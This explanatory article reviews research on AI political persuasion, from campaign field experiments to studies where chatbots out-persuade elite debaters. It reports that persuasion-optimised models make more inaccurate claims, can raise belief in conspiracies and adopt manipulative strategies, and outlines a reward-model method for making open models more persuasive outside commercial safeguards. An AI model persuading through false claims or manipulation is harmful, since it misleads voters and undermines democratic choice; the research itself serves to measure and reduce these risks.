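# AI persuasion and political power: wealth, entrenchment and foreign interference

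## Money, messages and votes before AI

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. In politics it mostly involves language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write campaign material or argue with voters directly. In some experiments, conversations with a model have moved political opinions further than skilled human persuaders could. It is unclear whether this ability will mainly serve people who already have money, public office or control of the best models, and whether it will help governments interfere in other countries' politics.

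Rich people, parties and states were paying to persuade people long before AI, and political scientists have spent decades measuring how well it works. Any claim about AI has to start from those measurements, which show smaller effects than most people expect.

### From resources to power

Money can turn into political power through a sequence of steps:

1. Someone with resources pays for messages, such as advertisements, leaflets or canvassers at the door.
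2. The messages reach people.
3. Some of those people change their minds.
4. Enough of them vote differently to alter who holds office, or what officeholders dare to do.
5. Officeholders adopt policies that suit the payer. Some of those policies protect the payer's wealth or position, which then pays for the next round.

How many voters a message persuades depends on both how many it reaches and how many of those change their minds. If it reaches one voter in ten and persuades one in a hundred of those, it persuades one voter in a thousand. A rich group can also use its money to gain power without persuading the public of anything, mainly by lobbying.

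Persuasion here includes both true and false content. A doctor who talks a patient into a vaccination and a swindler are both persuading someone. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Elections depend on persuasion, so any objection to wealthy persuaders has to be that they manipulate people or that they can afford so much more persuasion than everyone else.

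A message's persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between people who received it and a comparison group who did not. If 52% of the first group support a candidate and 50% of the second do, the effect is two percentage points. Reach is a separate quantity, the number of people who receive the message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. They point out that most experiments on AI measure only acceptance, because the participants have already agreed to take part.

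Rulers can use their power to make themselves harder to remove, which is called entrenchment. For instance, they can rewrite election rules or convince the public that they deserve to stay.

### How little campaigns persuade

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) gathered 40 field experiments, in which real American campaigns contacted some voters and not others, and added nine studies of their own with a canvassing organisation. In most of the nine, voters first filled in a long online survey that looked unrelated to any campaign. Canvassers later knocked on their doors and delivered either a political pitch or a placebo message, and a follow-up survey asked about the candidates. People who open the door to strangers may differ from people who don't, so the placebo ensured that the comparison group had also opened the door.

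The averages below are in percentage points of support. The interval beside each is the range that the data leave plausible.

| Type of contact | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, final two months, all contact | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, final two months, personal contact only | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
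| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means that a campaign wins over about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, or one in 175 at the upper end of the interval. Kalla and Broockman call this zero for practical purposes and attribute it to party labels. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard the arguments they care to hear, and most can vote for their party. Voters can't rely on party labels for ballot measures, which have none, or in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. The average effect in primaries is imprecisely estimated, but in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points.

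Persuasion early in a campaign fades before election day. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, then running for governor of Texas, raised his support by about five points months before the election, but the gain disappeared within a week. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but none of that gain remained near election day. The same canvassing in the final weeks had no measurable effect. Most persuasion experiments take place outside a campaign and measure opinions immediately after the message, so their results may not show how a message would affect an election.

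The estimate of zero is less certain than the total of 49 field experiments suggests. Recomputing the main average from the published intervals shows that a single direct-mail experiment, with an effect of 0.01 points, has nearly three quarters of the weight. Without it, the remaining studies average roughly 0.4 points, with an interval that still includes zero. There are only two estimates each for television and online advertising, where much of the money goes. The experiments also mostly measure one extra contact rather than a whole campaign, and Kalla and Broockman grant that many effects too small to detect could add up. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that one contact near a general election does very little, but it doesn't show that campaigns as a whole do nothing.

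There are exceptions, in which campaigns first identified voters they could persuade, but few campaigns can afford to do this. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position, then sent them leaflets correcting the mistaken belief that the Republican senator shared it. The leaflets shifted support by about four points. A canvassing organisation ran early experiments to find which voters responded to its pitch, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017), who worked with the organisation, estimate in a summary for practitioners that in one state this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition.

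### What testing adds to money

Campaigns have since found a cheaper way to experiment, which is to show draft advertisements to people in online surveys and see which ones work. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the complete archive of one testing company, Swayable, which contains 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements by 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive was complete, nobody could have left out the advertisements that failed. However, all the clients were Democratic or left-leaning, so the results may not apply to right-leaning campaigns.

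Each respondent watched either a campaign advertisement or a public service announcement, such as one on texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The average advertisement moved that rating by 2.3 points in the 2018 contests, 1.2 points in 2020 contests below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. These effects were measured in a survey, on people who had just watched the whole video. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, a list of corrections to the article, gives a conversion factor of about 100, which reduces an effect of 1.51 points in the survey to 0.015 in the field. The smaller figure is well within the interval from the field experiments, so the two bodies of evidence agree better than their headline numbers suggest.

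The more important finding is that some advertisements work much better than others. The standard deviation of their true effects is about half the average effect, so an advertisement 50% better than average is not unusual. Nobody can reliably pick the good ones beforehand. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as a negative tone, an appeal to emotion or a particular kind of messenger predicted success. Only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a consistent and statistically significant result, and features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020.

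Campaigns that can't tell from theory which advertisement will work best have to test them, and testing most helps the campaigns that buy the most airtime. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, starting from an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per vote won. Such figures are rough; Chen and colleagues use $100 per persuaded voter for ordinary campaign methods. In the simulations, the best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on experiments. Every campaign then won votes more cheaply, but the richest paid around $50 less per vote than the poorest, so a method open to all still widened the gap between large and small budgets. This result depends on the untested assumption that an advertisement that does twice as well in a survey also does twice as well on election day.

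### Why small effects can decide elections

In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 269 switches would have reversed the result. At one success per 800 contacts, a presidential campaign would have needed to contact about 215,000 people, which is well within its means.

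Donors can't easily target the races their money could decide, because nobody knows in advance which ones will come down to a few hundred votes. They have to spend on many races that their money won't affect. Their opponents are spending too. Field experiments measure the effect of one side's contact with voters while everything else is held fixed, but an election result depends on the difference between the two sides. If two campaigns have equal funding and equally good methods, their effects largely cancel out, however persuasive the methods are. A large advantage in money, or a method that only one side has, does not cancel out in this way. Small elections, primaries and ballot measures are even easier to influence, because fewer votes decide them or because voters have no party label to rely on.

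### Does policy follow the rich?

Winning votes is useful to a donor only if it affects policy, and political scientists disagree about how closely American policy already follows the preferences of the affluent. Most of the debate is about a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, and recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change.

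The preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy well when taken alone. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficient for the affluent stayed at 0.76 and that for interest groups at 0.56. They concluded that ordinary people mostly get what they want when the affluent want it too. In a later reply to critics, posted on the Election Law Blog, they repeated that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does". Journalists called the country an oligarchy, a word the study did not use for its finding.

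Bashir (2015) made the main statistical objection. Average and affluent citizens agree so often (a correlation of 0.78 even after Gilens and Page had corrected for survey error) that the data contain few cases where their influence can be separated, and a model can easily attribute to one group influence that both have. Bashir tested this on artificial data with the same correlation, in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over a fifth of the runs, the method still estimated average citizens' influence as essentially zero. Bashir also estimated that a true value of 0.41 is roughly 40% as likely as 0.03 to have produced the published result. The data therefore favour near-zero influence by only about two and a half to one, which is weak support for a claim of no influence at all.

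The raw counts also show a smaller gap than the coefficients suggest. When the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent did. Changes with at least 80% support among middle-income people became policy 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes with the same level of support among the affluent. The model also explains less than a tenth of the variation in what government did. Gilens and Page offered a partial answer to this last point. A household at the 90th percentile earned only about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, so a measure of the preferences of the truly rich might explain more.

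Another critic, Peter Enns, argued that income groups tend to rank policies in much the same order, so a government that listened only to the middle class would adopt nearly the same policies as one that listened only to the rich. Gilens replied to Enns in 2015 with *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* and returned to the statistics in 2016 with *Simulating Representation* (both listed in Gilens 2023). The disagreement is partly about values. People who get the policies they want only because more powerful people want them too are well served, but they have no power and would stop getting those policies if the two groups' preferences diverged.

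That exchange left the weaker claim better supported than the stronger one. Bashir accepts that earlier research found the wealthy have moderately more influence; the dispute is over whether average citizens have almost none. Neither side measured persuasion, which would be hard to detect in this kind of data. If the affluent persuaded everyone else to share their views, the surveys would show the groups agreeing, and the resulting policies would look like majority rule.

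### The worry as first stated for AI

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) gave an early account of how AI might change this picture. They define AI persuasion as any case in which an AI system changes its users' beliefs. They deliberately leave intent out of the definition, since a chatbot can change opinions without anyone meaning it to. Their central prediction is that persuasive power will move towards those best able to use the technology because they have AI experts, money and personal data. If governments barred companies from the most persuasive systems, however, the advantage might pass to states and criminals.

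Donors today have to pay for canvassers, writers and rounds of testing to persuade people, and much of the money is wasted. Burtell and Woodside suggest that if a company sold persuasion as a service, money alone might be enough to persuade a large audience. They also suggest that persuasion could entrench power, because some ideas strengthen the people who spread them. Their example is the divine right of kings, which helped monarchs argue that they need not answer to parliaments or popes.

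If machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs could depend on the very small group who run those machines, a danger that has little to do with campaign budgets. A model controller is whoever can decide how a model is trained, instructed and made available: a company, its owner, an insider or a government. A controller needn't buy airtime or knock on doors to reach people, because they already bring their questions to the model.

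These arguments rest on examples, not measured effects, and Burtell and Woodside raise some of the counterarguments themselves. People may distrust a machine, especially one run by a company or government they dislike. Persuasive writing can also have effects its author didn't intend. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but it led to food safety standards instead. Access to the tools may also spread beyond a few people. By their estimate, anyone could already run an openly published model the size of GPT-3, a leading system of 2020, on rented hardware for less than $20 an hour, which a challenger could afford as well as an incumbent.

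## How conversations with AI change political views

In experiments, a few minutes of typed conversation with a chatbot have shifted political opinions several times as much as campaign advertisements do. A chatbot, unlike an advertisement, can respond when someone disagrees, but the main reason for the larger effect appears to be that a language model can supply more facts, or claims that look like facts, than a person could type in the same time.

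### What happens in a persuasive conversation

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Researchers recruit people online and pay them to take part. Each participant rates, usually from 0 to 100, how much they agree with a political statement or which of two candidates they prefer.
2. The researchers give a model a prompt, a written instruction that sets the position it must argue for and often the style of argument.
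3. The participant and the model exchange messages. If the participant objects that a policy would cost too much, the model replies almost at once with several claims about the cost, and then deals with the next objection.
4. The participant gives a second rating. The researchers compare it with the ratings of a control group, whose members usually chatted with a model about something non-political.

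The effect is measured in points on the rating scale. A ten-point effect could come from everyone agreeing with the position a little more, so it doesn't necessarily mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested whether conversation persuades people more than a written argument does. Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model, while others talked with the same model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and conversation moved them 2.9 points more than that. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and conversation moved them 3.6 points more. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for far more than 200 words, so some of the gain may come from the amount of text rather than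 the model's ability to answer objections.

### Voters in three elections

The best-known experiments on candidates come from *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, press release, 2025). Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which tailored its arguments to their stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, commentary, 2025).

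The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. People who already supported a chatbot's candidate became only slightly more favourable. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, puts the 3.9-point shift at about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American result of a couple of points was "not a huge effect".

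The effects elsewhere were much larger. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points before each country's 2025 election. The shift also reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

The lack of party labels may explain the Massachusetts result, as it explains similar results in ordinary campaigns. The results may also have differed because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before late 2024. Both explanations are plausible but untested, since the experiments differed in other ways too.

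The researchers measured all these effects in surveys immediately after the conversation. The effects would presumably shrink in a real campaign, as those of advertisements do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that one open conversation about a universal basic income raised the share of Americans on the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert arguments during ordinary chatbot use raised it by about one point. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence that such persuasion works outside experiments.

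### Facts, tactics and personal data

The experiments give little support to the common fears that persuasive AI works by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by using a detailed profile of each voter.

Lin and colleagues classified 27 rhetorical strategies their chatbots used. Supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. Waldron cites a related experiment in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so deference to machines doesn't seem to explain the effect.

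In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared tactics on a much larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. A basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, produced an average effect of 8.3 points. A prompt that told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, 27% more. The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Two approaches that political scientists regard well did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and trades personal stories.

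Personal data made little difference, less than model size or further training for persuasion. The researchers put participants' opinions, and their reasons for them, into the prompt, and also trained models on data that included age, gender and party. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. A chatbot with no data on someone still learns about them from what they type, so this result reflects only the value of extra information. It still suggests that people mostly respond to the same arguments in similar ways, which weakens the claim that voter profiles are the key to persuasion.

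The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among models trained by their developers rather than by the researchers. These are correlations, and some are imprecise. Across the eight prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an uncertainty interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

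The choice of issues probably made opinions easier to move. For the first set of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten positions with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to shift either way. When they broadened the list, they removed topics about named individuals. The study therefore shows how far AI can move people's views on policies, many of which they may have thought little about. The American results of Lin and colleagues are a better guide to how far AI can move people's attachment to a party or a leader.

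### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims that the models made to people, and it rated 81% of them accurate. They had first compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. However, the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 10 in another.

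The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would have an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Such a model made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

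False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one large model to use invented information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that helped run the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that has to keep producing facts may eventually run out of reliable ones. If so, inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims, and a persuader who cared about the truth could avoid much of it by accepting a somewhat smaller effect.

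But false claims do little to make people distrust or resist a persuader. In later experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A model can therefore argue effectively for a false position, and *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

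*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people can inspect and reject the reasons they are given. Participants in these experiments could do so in principle, but they evidently didn't detect many of the false reasons, which complicates the distinction.

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people also judged the claims and found the same difference. Gordon Pennycook, a co-author of the study, compares this with a repeated finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information, a pattern that models may have learned from their training text.

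### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled people, a harder test than comparing it with advertisements. Across the four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and in the three experiments on political opinion they were given the facts-and-evidence prompt from the 2025 study.

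The human opponents were skilled and had strong incentives. A tournament with 1,154 entrants, who held 9,475 conversations, selected the best amateurs. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues that everyone would argue about, were paid for about eight hours of research, and received a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The four most persuasive people in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations before taking part.

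| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best amateurs from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every human group, and more persuasive than humans on all ten issues. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, the most persuasive, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group.

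To help the debaters catch up, they were given two four-hour coaching sessions in which they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more claims, but their average effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

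The human persuaders were handicapped because they couldn't paste text or start typing while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers would be faster. The persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a message from a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive. The result is therefore about typed argument between strangers, a format that suits a language model.

### Slowing the AI down

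The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made it wait about 92 seconds before each message and adjusted its prompts daily until its messages averaged 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

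The researchers assigned participants at random to the fast or the slow AI, so the experiment is good evidence about what caused the AI's lead. The same models lost that lead when they had to write at human speed and length, so it did not come from a deeper understanding of people or better-chosen words. It also did not come from keeping people talking for longer, because conversations with both versions ran to about the same number of turns. The experiment can't show whether speed or length matters more, as both changed together.

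It is less certain that more text persuades people because it contains more claims. The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds in a conversation of the median length, 14 minutes. The slow AI made about 12. With the slow AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned were almost 12 points lower, about twice the drop in their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood. Across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, it made little difference whether the persuader was a human or a machine.

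But the number of claims doesn't explain everything. Judging by the reported percentages, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slow AI, yet they were about as persuasive. Each of their claims seems to have persuaded people more. Additional claims may have less and less effect, or skilled people may choose their arguments better. More claims could help for several reasons. Each may add a little, a larger number may make it more likely that one of them appeals to a particular person, or a long list may simply look like a strong case. The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right.

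In 71% of their conversations, the humans reported relying mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening instead of facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, so there is little sign that the humans chose the wrong approach.

If the AI's advantage comes from how much it writes, the advantage should be largest where people will read long replies and smaller where they won't, such as in text messages. It may also be smaller in speech, which limits how much anyone can say in a minute, but the experiment used only typed conversation. Still, the slow AI was as persuasive as coached, international-level debaters, and hardly any campaign could recruit many of them.

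### How long the effects last

Participants might forget the arguments, hear the other side, or drift back to their old opinions. Several teams contacted people again to find out.

| Experiment | Time after the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US voters | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Velez and colleagues, views on social media | Three weeks | About 60% |
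| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

In the longest follow-up, 2,782 people answered the same questions again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the experiments but not this follow-up, and about three in ten of the original participants didn't return. But people came back at similar rates whether they had talked to AI or a human, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points.

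Opinions seem to move back toward where they started, quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank by 60% every month, it would be too small to measure after ten months. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models.

The persistence also suggests that participants were not merely telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear, a common concern about survey experiments, because they would have little reason to keep doing so months later. For a campaign, the one-month figures matter most. Advertisements for Rick Perry in Texas lost their whole effect within a week, whereas a third of the chatbots' effect in the US study remained after a month of the presidential campaign. Conversations in the last weeks before an election could therefore still influence votes, but a conversation a year earlier would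 probably do very little on its own. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion helps a politician only if it affects what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign eight real British petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, animal welfare and democratic reform. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a model tried to persuade participants to sign. They were counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and accepted updates from the organisation behind the petition.

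The conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organisation by about eight pence out of a small bonus. In a more tedious task, where participants could click up to 100 times to raise more money, the conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and that result depended largely on a single petition about child poverty.

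Surprisingly, changes in opinion didn't predict changes in behaviour. The facts-and-evidence prompt was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst of eight at getting people to sign it. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies. Across the versions of the AI in each experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on behaviour was close to zero.

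That last result is weaker than it looks because it comes from only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a fairly strong positive correlation. In the second experiment, all the prompts were also about equally effective at getting people to sign, which left little variation for opinion change to predict. The ranking of the prompts is better evidence that opinion and action have different causes.

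Existing opinions help explain the gap. In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. Campaigns make the same distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. AI conversations could therefore help a party without converting anyone, by getting more of its sympathisers to act, and experiments that measure only opinions wouldn't detect this.

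The last of the four experiments against human experts also measured behaviour. Eighteen fundraisers from the canvassing firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to raise money for Save the Children. After the conversation, each of 2,888 participants (including a control group) could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to explain what donations achieve in practice, an approach that had worked in the petition experiments. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

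The AI's lead here was about three to one, but it amounted to 15 pence per person, out of money participants had just received. The canvassing firm had earlier run real campaigns for the same charity and raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Persuading people to give that much of their own money is harder than what the AI had to do. Changing a vote is also harder, and none of these experiments recorded votes.

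## Does the most capable model give its owner an edge?

AI's advantage over human persuaders shifts political power only if some people benefit from it more than others, because equally matched campaigns largely cancel each other out.

An owner's edge could come from a more capable model, better training for persuasion, more data about users, or greater speed, all of which researchers have measured to some extent. The edge could also come from a model that nobody else can use, or from freedom to ignore the rules that bind other users, but these two possibilities are supported almost entirely by argument rather than measurement.

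### Bigger models are only slightly more persuasive

In their 2025 study of British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that differed more than ten-thousandfold in the computing power used to train them. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain over the whole range was more than six points, so the smallest models were much less persuasive.

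The leading companies' models are much closer to one another in size, and the pattern was hard to find among them. When the researchers gave open-source models identical training in conversation, the gain per tenfold increase was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained themselves, it was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which is compatible with no trend.

Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished base model behaves, made a larger difference. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. In a direct comparison, the newer version led by 3.5 points, slightly more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. It also beat GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), which are probably much larger.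 OpenAI keeps its methods private, so outsiders can't tell what made the newer version more persuasive, or whether anyone intended it. The newer version's claims were also accurate less often, by about 13 percentage points.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. In one method, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This made the model only 0.26 points more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

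Their other method used a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies will work:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations and recorded how far each participant's opinion moved.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn.
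4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This made two of Meta's open-weight Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. Anyone can run and alter these models because Meta publishes their trained parameters. The smaller one, with eight billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Across the study, post-training raised persuasion by up to 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

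That conclusion needs a qualification, because the small model had help from a large one. The reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on data from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone repeating the work would need substitutes for both the model and the data. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues explain that the UK AI Security Institute doesn't let them share most transcripts, partly because transcripts marked with persuasion results could be used to train persuasion models. Conversations with known results may therefore be harder to obtain than computing power.

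The reward model helped the companies' own models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. Those models' drafts may have been more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose between. In this study, the method therefore narrowed the gap between weak and strong models.

Researchers don't agree on which kind of training makes a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read political texts. Training on examples of persuasive arguments made a small open-weight model more persuasive, but further training on preferences between arguments added nothing. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), a university-led team, trained a model that fully persuaded its listeners 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best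 model without such training. The listeners were simulated by language models, which may not respond as people do.

Training a model only to succeed at persuasion can also change how it persuades. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that such training made small open-weight models use far more of the strategies that the researchers counted as misaligned. Penalising those strategies during training improved the balance between persuasion and good conduct.

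### How the leading companies compare

The best evidence that newer models persuade better comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). Its two experiments, with 19,145 American participants in total, tested seven frontier models, meaning models among the most capable at the time.

In the first (August 2025), chatbots argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay, or against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. For comparison, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate making the case. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of participants who took the persuader's side.

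| Persuader | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human advocate on video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

Every model was more persuasive than the video. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, members of the same team found no significant difference between Claude 3.5, an older model, and campaign advertisements.

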